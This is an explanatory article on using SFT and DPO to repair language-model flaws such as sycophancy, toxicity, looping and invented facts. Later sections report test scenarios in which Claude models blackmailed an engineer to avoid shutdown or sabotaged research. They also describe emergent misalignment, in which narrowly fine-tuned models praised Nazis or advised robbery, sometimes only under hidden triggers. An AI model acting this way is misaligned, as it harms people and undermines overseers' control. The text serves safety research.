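| The user begins by saying they believe it is Canberra. | Agrees | Disagrees |
| The model has said Canberra. The user quotes a passage calling Sydney the largest city. | Stays with Canberra and explains why the passage does not settle the matter | Switches to Sydney |

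Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models on pairs like those in the top two rows. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes 1,000 pairs made from trivia questions, with the user's stated opinion balanced between right and wrong so that the model would not learn to always disagree. The bottom row includes a misleading passage because the evidence in Ma and colleagues' data always supported the right answer, so a model could do well by changing its answer whenever somebody quoted a reference.

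The developer also sets some examples aside for testing, and these should differ from the training examples in more than wording. A demonstration in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide teaches GPT-4.1 mini a warmer tone for a shop, using 500 preference pairs that a model generated from ten customer questions. The code takes the first 400 pairs for training and the last 50 for testing. Because the list groups the variants by original question, 49 of the 50 test questions derive from a single one about faster shipping, which is also in the training set. The average friendliness score rose by 0.45 from about 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 4, but this is weak evidence of the model's tone on other subjects. The rejected answers were also artificial, since they came from a model told to be terse and impolite, whereas the assistant was already fairly pleasant.

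Another useful safeguard is a placebo. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* includes a training run on the same prompts with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled at random. If a model improves just as much after this run, the labels did not cause the improvement.

### Models that give in under pressure

Developers have used SFT against this kind of sycophancy since at least 2023, when Jerry Wei and colleagues trained models on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth. Ma and colleagues tested whether such training also makes models reject good evidence. They asked questions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right answer.

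Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 71% of its correct answers under pressure and Qwen3-8B gave up 17%. When given the note, Llama corrected 61% of its wrong answers and Qwen corrected 54%. Ma and colleagues then trained each model on a few hundred to about 1,800 pairs, using DPO and, separately, SFT on the chosen answers alone. They tested the models on different questions. The table shows the changes for three of the models in percentage points, averaged over four sets of questions. Lower rates of giving in and higher rates of accepting evidence are improvements.

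| Model and training pairs | Giving in, DPO | Giving in, SFT | Accepting evidence, DPO | Accepting evidence, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pressure only | −32 | −17 | −16 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with counterexamples | −21 | −14 | +8 | +4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, pressure only | −17 | −17 | −2 | −4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, with counterexamples | −12 | −14 | +2 | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B, pressure only | +11 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
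| Qwen3-8B, with counterexamples | +8 | −1 | +2 | +4 |

Llama and Gemma accepted evidence less often after training without the counterexamples and more often after training with them, although adding the counterexamples also made both models somewhat less resistant to pressure. The effect was greatest on a set of true-or-false claims, where DPO on the pressure pairs alone made Llama give in 33 points less often but accept a correct note 54 points less often. With the counterexamples added, Llama still gave in 26 points less often, and it accepted a correct note 1 point more often. On mathematics problems, however, the same training made Llama give in 11 points more often.

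Neither method was better overall. DPO had the larger effect on Llama, the two were about equal on Gemma, and DPO made Qwen worse. The dataset sizes suggest one reason for Qwen's result. Gemma correctly answered about 1,203 of the questions used to build pairs, then gave in to pressure on about 804 of them. The remaining 399 exactly match its number of pressure pairs, so the pairs seem to come from questions on which a model had kept its correct answer. Qwen rarely gave in, so it received the most pressure pairs, 1,006, but few of them can have covered its actual failures. If this is right, the rejected answers were not Qwen's own mistakes either. A dataset built from logged failures would avoid both problems.

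A model often answers correctly until the user reveals an opinion. To fix this, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's answer to a plain multiple-choice question, added a remark in which the user favours a wrong option, and used SFT to teach the model to give its original answer anyway. The method needs no human corrections, and the training answers are always up to date because they come from the model itself. They compared it with SFT on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with DPO, using the model's answer to the plain question as chosen and its answer to the altered question as rejected.

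On four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, SFT on the model's own answers gave better results than SFT on answers borrowed from GPT-3.5 Turbo, except for a tie on sycophancy with the smallest model. Training on its own answers did not lower a model's accuracy on ordinary questions, and accuracy rose slightly for the two largest Gemma models. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo was a weaker model, the comparison shows that borrowing worse answers is harmful but doesn't establish whether borrowing equally good ones would matter.

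DPO was extremely effective on the smallest model but did worst of all the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together with the results for Llama and Qwen, this suggests that DPO may help most where the fault is common. If a model already ignores the user's remark, its two answers will be similar, and training on the pair may teach it an accidental difference between them. Neither group tested this explanation.

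Consistency training also includes no examples where the user's opinion should matter, so it teaches the model to ignore that opinion entirely. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. The method relies on the model's original answer being good, so it can extend existing good behaviour to new situations but cannot teach behaviour the model lacks.

### What DPO adds in an open recipe

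The Allen Institute for AI's public recipes for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 use SFT, then DPO, then RL on tasks with checkable answers. The institute releases the model after each stage, so outsiders can measure the effect of DPO. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, mathematics scores rose after DPO, while instruction following fell slightly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the DPO stage also made this model much more sycophantic.

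The study used 1,000 exam questions that every tested model answered correctly, and 11 differently worded objections to each answer. After SFT, Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time. The rate was 32% after DPO and stayed roughly the same after RL. The preference data contained no obvious cause of this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and just 11 involved a user correcting a fact. The model did not wrongly give in to the user in any of those 11 examples.

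The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This is an easy way to get pairs in which one answer is reliably better. But the larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection, and Olmo learned this difference during DPO along with the others.

Blank and colleagues confirmed the explanation by swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones. Training on these pairs reduced the rate of giving in to 0.6%, compared with 35% with the original labels. The swap would be a poor repair because it also teaches the model to prefer a much weaker model's writing. The researchers then trained 15 more models on answers from other pairs of writers. The ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the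 variation among the trained models.

Blank and colleagues tried cleaning the data afterwards, but removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) similarly reports that removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. A developer searching the data for sycophantic answers would have found nothing worth deleting, because the trait was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

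SFT on the chosen answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other preference methods, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, raised it at least as much as DPO. The Tülu 3 results show that preference training doesn't have to increase sycophancy. Tülu 3's original preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in those pairs with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

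When repairing a flaw, it is safest to take both answers in each pair from the model under repair, as Wang and colleagues did, so that the answers differ mainly in the flaw. A developer who uses answers from other models should first test those models for known flaws. The sycophancy test is also worth running after every DPO repair, even one that targets a flaw other than sycophancy.

### False statements and endless loops

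In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) used a preference method to make models more truthful. They took good answers from a public dataset with 64,000 prompts and had the model they were repairing insert mistakes into them, such as wrong facts, faulty logic or invented details. They then trained it with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses single labelled answers, labelling the originals as good and the altered versions as bad. For comparison, they trained other copies on the dataset's own good and bad answers, where the bad answers were simply those with lower ratings.

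On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, Llama-3-8B gave the highest probability to the true answer on 36% of questions before training, 39% after ordinary preference training and 55% after training on inserted errors. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 42%, 51% and 60%. For Qwen2.5-14B they were 51.5%, 52.0% and 52.5%, so training brought almost no benefit.

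Scores on a broad test of knowledge changed by at most one point, which suggests that the models did not learn new facts. They probably became better at favouring true statements over false ones when they already had the relevant knowledge. The test also resembles the training, because both pair a correct statement with a plausible wrong one. A multiple-choice score does not measure whether the models would invent fewer facts in a long answer.

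In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) adapted two Qwen 3 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, to the languages of Uganda. They first continued pretraining on text from books, radio broadcasts and other sources, then used SFT on 2,347 translation tasks and 726 general conversations. The resulting models translated well, but as chat assistants they made up facts and were prone to repeating a phrase endlessly.

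Akera and colleagues then used DPO on two sets of pairs. In the first set, the rejected answers contained false statements. For example, one rejected answer gave the title of Buganda's king as Mwami, while the chosen answer gave it as Kabaka. In the second set, the rejected answers repeated the same words over and over. In response to a request for a cover letter in the Rukonjo language, the chosen answer was a proper letter and the rejected one repeated two words.

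DPO has an advantage here because the looping text can serve as the rejected answer, so the loss penalises it directly. Akera and colleagues used a version of DPO with an added SFT term, which they found more stable and, in their subjective judgement, better than standard DPO. However, they did not publish rates of looping or invented facts before and after this step. Volunteers who tried the models still found invented facts, and the models would try to answer questions about things that do not exist.

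SFT was enough for two other faults in the same project. Early versions tended to repeat the user's instruction. The team stopped this by computing the loss only on the answer, so that training no longer taught the model to write instructions. Early versions also kept referring to previous questions after the user had changed the subject, so the team added SFT examples that joined several unrelated requests into one conversation. In each case, the team could either remove the part of the training that caused the fault or show the model exactly what to do.

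### Learning from users' edits

When a user corrects a model's draft, the product's logs contain a preference pair, with the edited version as chosen and the draft as rejected. Misra and colleagues, whose theoretical comparison of SFT and DPO appeared earlier, also tested both methods on such records. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and a larger model simulated a user with a hidden list of preferences for each type of document, such as bullet points or a formal greeting. A thorough user corrected a draft to match the whole list, while a partial user fixed only a few items in each draft.

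The researchers trained copies of Llama on the edits and had each write 200 new drafts for a thorough user. The table gives the average amount of editing, counted in words and divided by the length of the draft. Lower numbers are better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
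| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, SFT on summaries worked well when the edits were thorough but hardly at all when they were partial. On emails, DPO worked equally well with both kinds of edit. Combining the SFT and DPO losses worked far better than either alone on summaries, but barely better than no training on emails with partial edits.

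Misra and colleagues found that summarisation models trained with DPO, alone or with the SFT term, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Akera and colleagues had used DPO to remove this same fault in Sunflower. The results may differ because the Sunflower pairs marked loops as bad, while the edit records presumably contained few loops to reject. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before measuring the edits, so their scores make DPO look better than it would have to a real user.

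Since no method was best everywhere, they also tried keeping all the trained models in service and gradually sending more requests to whichever one needed the least editing. At its worst, this approach trailed the best method by about as much as the combined loss did at its worst. It makes sense for a company with enough traffic. However, real users may be harder to learn from than simulated ones, because they don't work from a fixed list of preferences and may edit a good draft because their plans have changed.

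### Choosing which failures to train on

A popular product may produce far more failures than a developer can correct, so it matters which ones go into the dataset. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (Li and Wang, 2025) compared several ways of choosing half of a dataset meant to make models less toxic. The experiments used four older models with 0.8 to 2.8 billion weights. One method, K-Center, repeatedly adds the example least like those already chosen. Another, CCS, samples evenly across the range from easy to hard examples. Li and Wang's own method groups examples by meaning and takes those furthest from the middle of each group.

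The choice of examples made a large difference to training on non-toxic text, which uses the same loss as SFT. In GPT-2 XL, toxicity after this training ranged from 10.8% with K-Center to 27.7% with CCS. After DPO, it was between 36% and 41% for every choice. Li and Wang therefore describe DPO as more robust, but in this model it consistently removed less toxicity.

They conclude that their own method usually gives the best balance of results, but random selection sometimes beat it. In one case, training on a random half of the data reduced toxicity 2.4 times as much as training on all of it. That result may owe much to chance, especially because the toxicity test had only 50 prompts. A random sample is therefore a reasonable starting point, and a more elaborate method is worth adopting only if it clearly does better on the developer's own model.

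The content of preference pairs can matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues added reversed pairs, in which a rejected answer wins under a prompt that it satisfies. These made up only 16% of the data but improved the model's ranking of reversed test pairs, while adding the same number of duplicated ordinary pairs did not. Creating the prompts by mechanically altering the condition that an answer had violated gave just under half the improvement of writing a new prompt to fit the whole answer.

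Adding the reversed pairs also limited how much longer the model's answers became. DPO on ordinary pairs alone raised the average answer on one instruction-following test from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens, perhaps because a longer answer has more chances to meet every condition. With the reversed pairs added, the average was 2,565 tokens. On another instruction-following test, the average score was 87.2 before training, 87.4 with ordinary pairs alone and 90.3 with the reversed pairs added. When the researchers repeated the comparison with three random starting points, the advantage shrank to about one point. On the first test, the model followed instructions less well with three reversed pairs for every ten ordinary ones than with ordinary pairs alone.

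### Matching the method to the flaw

SFT is the natural choice when a developer can show the model a complete good answer, as in fixing Sunflower's difficulty in changing subjects or when there is a thorough set of user edits. It also suits faults that appear only in certain circumstances, because the developer can use the model's own answer from other circumstances as the target. Irpan and colleagues' results on Gemini 2.5 Flash are the best evidence for this, because the other experiments used much less capable models.

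DPO is more useful when the bad answer has a fault that good examples would not teach the model to avoid, such as a loop, or when the available corrections are only partly good. It should also suit changes in tone, since people can often compare two styles more easily than they can write an ideal answer. But the main direct evidence for this is a small demonstration by OpenAI, which did not compare DPO with SFT.

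Fixing repetition loops and invented facts in a newly adapted model probably requires both methods. SFT first teaches the model to converse, and DPO with an SFT term then discourages particular failures. If the model gives in under pressure, the counterexamples matter more than the choice of method, and developers should try both methods on their model. Rao and colleagues improved truthfulness scores with preference training, but they did not run SFT on the same good answers, so their results don't establish whether SFT would have done worse.

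These recommendations rest mostly on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the results seem to change with size. The gain in truthfulness nearly vanished at 14 billion, and DPO was highly effective on the smallest Gemma model but the weakest method on Gemini. The tests are also much simpler than real use. They rely on multiple-choice questions, a few stock objections and simulated users, while a real user may argue for an hour, mix good evidence with bad and never say which answer was right. None of these experiments measured how often ordinary users encountered the flaw before and after the repair.

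## How far a fix spreads

Developers can write corrections for only a small sample of a model's failures, so a fix is far more useful if it spreads to situations outside the training data. Some fixes trained in English have also worked in other languages, and some trained on giving advice have also worked when the model acts as an agent. Bad behaviour can spread just as widely, and researchers disagree about what determines how far the effects of training reach.

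### Why a few examples can change so much

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers fine-tuning really has to adjust. They froze a pretrained model's weights, θ₀, and replaced ordinary fine-tuning with

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here z is a short list of numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads them over all the weights, so changing one number shifts the whole model in that number's own random pattern. Training can change only the numbers in z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the fewest numbers z needs for the model to reach 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, the model trained through z has to get 76.5% right.

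RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 dials to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. Larger models generally needed fewer, and the number fell steadily as the researchers pretrained a model from scratch. They concluded that better pretraining leaves less for fine-tuning to add. The 90% threshold is lenient for a yes-or-no question, because a model that always gives the more common answer is right at least half the time, but 207 dials is still a tiny fraction of RoBERTa-Large's weights.

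In LIMA, a 2023 study that fine-tuned a language model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, Chunting Zhou and colleagues reached a similar view of chat assistants. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that this kind of training mainly teaches a model which formats to answer in and does not fundamentally change how it makes decisions.

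Later work supports the idea that small changes can have large effects, but the training method matters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. RL raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while SFT raised it to only 83%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. The researchers suggest that the model has to absorb every detail of the example answers in SFT, whereas the reward in RL indicates which part matters.

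Some of that improvement may be superficial in Zhou's sense. In a second comparison in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88% on the same problems, so the lower starting score may be partly due to answers in the wrong format. But training the 13 numbers also raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% for full training, and format alone seems unlikely to explain that gain.

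None of this predicts which other behaviour a small change will affect. Aghajanyan and colleagues linked low intrinsic dimension to mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates such limits for tiny updates like Morris's. These limits are guaranteed only if the new examples come from the same source as the training examples, but a repaired chatbot receives requests of every kind.

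### From English to other languages

Translation is a clean test of how far a fix spreads, because the fault stays the same while nearly every word changes. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with DPO on 24,576 English preference pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They tested the models in 17 languages, using prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, and an automatic scorer checked them for toxicity. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages.

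| Model | Before DPO | After DPO in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion weights | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, but this may be due to the training method rather than their size. Every weight was trained in the two smallest models, while the rest were trained with LoRA-style updates, which have under 2% as many trainable parameters.

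To explain the transfer, the researchers examined mGPT's neurons. Neurons make up much of a language model, and each one responds to some pattern in the text and then makes certain tokens more probable. The researchers found that 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons were active on toxic English prompts and promoted toxic words. Several of them promoted words with related meanings in many languages. When the researchers manually reduced the activity of these 36 neurons, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on the scorer's scale from 0 to 1. English DPO had also made the neurons less active in the other languages. The fix apparently spread because the languages share these neurons.

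If so, the fix should spread best to languages that the model represents in much the same way as English. The researchers tested how well they could match English sentences to their translations using mGPT's internal activity. Toxicity fell more in languages where this matching worked better, with a correlation of 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages. It fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other close relatives of English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found a similar pattern with SFT, which reduced toxicity more in Indo-European languages than in others.

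Training a model to refuse dangerous requests carries over to other languages much less well than training it to be less toxic. Li, Yong and Bach cite earlier studies in which English safety training gave little protection even in Chinese. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), reports that safety behaviour often degrades in languages with little training text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that harmful prompts in such languages produce internal activity only weakly connected to the patterns that harmful English prompts produce. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can become less toxic just by suppressing certain words, but has to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse it. The choice of languages also matters, because Li, Yong and Bach could test only those that their toxicity scorer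 supports, which leaves out the ones where refusal fails most often.

Some researchers now target the parts of the model that several languages share. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) trains neurons that serve safety in several languages, and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) does the same with larger pathways through the network. The second paper concludes that transfer depends on where training changes the model, not on how many weights it changes. A developer who makes an ordinary repair in English should still check it in every language the product supports.

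### Teaching Claude to explain itself

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fixed what it calls agentic misalignment. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured this behaviour with three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

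The researchers came to favour the simplest of three explanations for the behaviour, which was that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which Claude had no tools. In an unfamiliar role, Claude seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in the fiction in its pretraining data. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this account. The other two explanations were that Anthropic's training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, or that the behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks.

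The researchers tried the obvious fix, training the model on similar scenarios. They generated about 10,000 transcripts (some 30 million tokens) and kept only those in which the assistant took no misaligned action. SFT on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misaligned actions from 22% to 15%.

They then produced new answers to the same kind of scenario with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules. They removed the instructions before training so the model would learn to answer this way without them. The assistant in these transcripts again resisted every temptation but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. The best set of instructions reduced the rate to about 3%.

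The final approach used training data that did not resemble the test. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much more freedom automated defences should have to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, discusses an earlier blackout and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios.

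| SFT data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had already trained one of its products, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the test-like scenarios and seen the weakness of this approach. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The fix was narrow, and it also made the blackmail test less useful as a warning of other problems.

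Nearly all the benefit of the advice came from rewriting the answers, as the bottom row of the table shows. To build the dataset, Claude generated dilemmas from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, then improved the wording of each question and drafted an answer. Another copy of Claude rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Leaving out the improvements to the questions raised the rate of misaligned actions only to 2%, within the margin of error, but leaving out the rewriting of the answers raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no repair. Conversations about ethical dilemmas therefore did little good by themselves.

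Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their results suggest this, but rewriting the answers may have changed much else, such as how thorough or careful they were. A stricter test would use equally polished answers with and without the reasons. The advice was also closer to the test than it looks. Although the test's format was new to the model, the process for generating the dilemmas began with a summary of the fault, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests.

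### Training on documents

If Claude learned how AIs behave from fiction, training it on better fiction might help. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining material, such as blog posts, academic papers and stories, rather than on conversations. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents that discuss the constitution, as well as stories about AIs that live up to it. They trained a base model on these texts and then on a small set of general chats, so that it could hold a conversation.

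A large, well-made collection cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting figure is much higher than the 22% above because it covers only the blackmail scenarios and comes from a model with little other post-training. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 stories that emphasised traits such as calmness and healthy boundaries made misaligned actions 1.3 to 3 times rarer than with the other documents alone. The researchers are unsure whether those traits mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

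Documents also taught the contents of the constitution better than the same material written as questions and answers. The researchers suspect this is because a model normally learns facts from documents. Training on answers that contain facts it has never seen may instead teach it that the assistant makes things up.

A repair made early in post-training is of little use if later stages undo it. To test whether they do, the researchers prepared four copies of a smaller Claude model, one with only general SFT and three that had also trained on the documents. They then trained all four with the same RL for harmlessness. The three copies trained on the documents kept their lead over the first throughout. This is encouraging, but the RL pushed in the same direction as the documents, so the result does not show that the improvement would survive rewards that favour cheating. Kutasov and colleagues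 say they would not expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in that case.

Variety helped in RL too. The researchers added descriptions of irrelevant tools to ordinary chats containing harmful requests, and made the system prompts more varied. Models trained on this mixture improved faster on the honeypots, though the effect was small.

The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Their tests cover a finite set of scenarios, so Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on agentic misalignment does not guarantee good behaviour in others. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the methods may work differently on other companies' models. The researchers also cannot fully explain why training on documents works better than training on chats. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests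 that the model does not completely identify with the character in the documents.

### The same examples with different lessons

A set of examples is usually consistent with more than one lesson. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that the documents a model is trained on before SFT can determine which lesson it learns. They trained two copies of a Llama base model with 8 billion weights on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. After SFT, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

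Li, Wichers and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment in two larger open models. The documents discussed why a model should accept being replaced, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The SFT data were simple conversations, each with one question and one answer. Before the repair, Qwen2.5-32B took misaligned actions in 68% of tests and Qwen3-32B in 54%. SFT on answers with written-out reasoning reduced these rates to 48% and 14%. Documents followed by SFT reduced them to 5% and 7%, much lower than either step achieved alone.

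The documents also cut the number of SFT examples that Qwen2.5-32B needed to reach the same result by a factor of about 40. But for Qwen3-32B, SFT with written-out reasoning caught up with up to 80,000 examples, and both methods scored near zero, which is nearly perfect. Documents may therefore matter less to a company that can do a lot of SFT, although scores this close to perfect cannot show which method is better.

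The researchers also used the method to compare rules with reasons. Starting from five rules, they wrote one version that explained each rule's purpose and another of the same length that added more detailed rules. Both versions reduced misaligned actions compared with the five rules alone, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. This study shares some researchers with the Claude study, so its support is not fully independent, but it used open models and its code is public.

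### Bad behaviour that spreads

The effects of training can also spread in unwanted ways, as they did with ChatGPT's goblins. The most studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

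*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparisons from the original study. One model was trained on secure answers to the same requests, and another on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. This shows that the insecure code caused broad misalignment only when the request gave no innocent reason for it, and that training on code in general was not the cause.

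Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other fields. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or another subject, and every dataset made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for instance, it suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct answers had no such effect. Subtle errors, which are harder to spot when checking a dataset by eye, did slightly more harm than absurd ones. RL that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect, so a model can acquire it without imitating another model's bad answers.

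A dataset for repairing a model may contain some bad answers by accident. In Wang's experiments, training on health advice caused misalignment when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, while training on code did so only when 75% of the examples were insecure. Answers written by people can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) built one dataset from the most down-voted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum and another from the most up-voted. Both caused some broad misalignment, and the down-voted answers caused more.

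### How completely it reverses

Wang and colleagues also found that the damage was easy to reverse. They continued SFT on the insecure-code model, this time with secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, but the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. They suggest that good data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, while good data from the original field comes closer to undoing the training.

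Rao, Gong and colleagues questioned how robust this recovery is. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first the recovery looked even stronger than Wang's, because 40 good examples realigned the model and further bad advice did not misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned a second time. They used one model and mostly one subject, so this does not refute OpenAI's result, but it shows that an apparent change in values can depend on something as trivial as the length of the training answers.

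Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that ordinary tests miss. They took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

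Mixing good data with bad from the start hid much more of the misalignment. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good chats, it gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions but 22.3% of those with the coding instruction. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Tests of a repair should therefore include questions that resemble the data behind the original fault, even if they seem unrelated to the fault itself.

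### What decides whether training spreads

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model adopts a character. Pretraining text contains many kinds of people, and bad advice becomes more probable if the model writes as someone who would give it. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore lower the loss by strengthening such a character, including the character's other habits. This would also explain why stories about admirable AIs improved Claude's behaviour in situations that weren't in the stories.

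Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which responded to speech by morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results with four open models and traced the features to web texts about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant internal patterns before any harmful fine-tuning, so they are more likely to be a cause of the misalignment and not just an effect.

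These features may not be the only route to misalignment, however. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to selected features during training. This prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but it came back when training continued.

Another explanation emphasises the intention that the data imply. The model trained on insecure code for a class saw the same code as the misaligned one, but because the code was for a class, the examples suggested a helpful assistant. Inoculation prompting applies this idea by adding an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The developer leaves the instruction out afterwards, and the bad behaviour spreads less in ordinary use.

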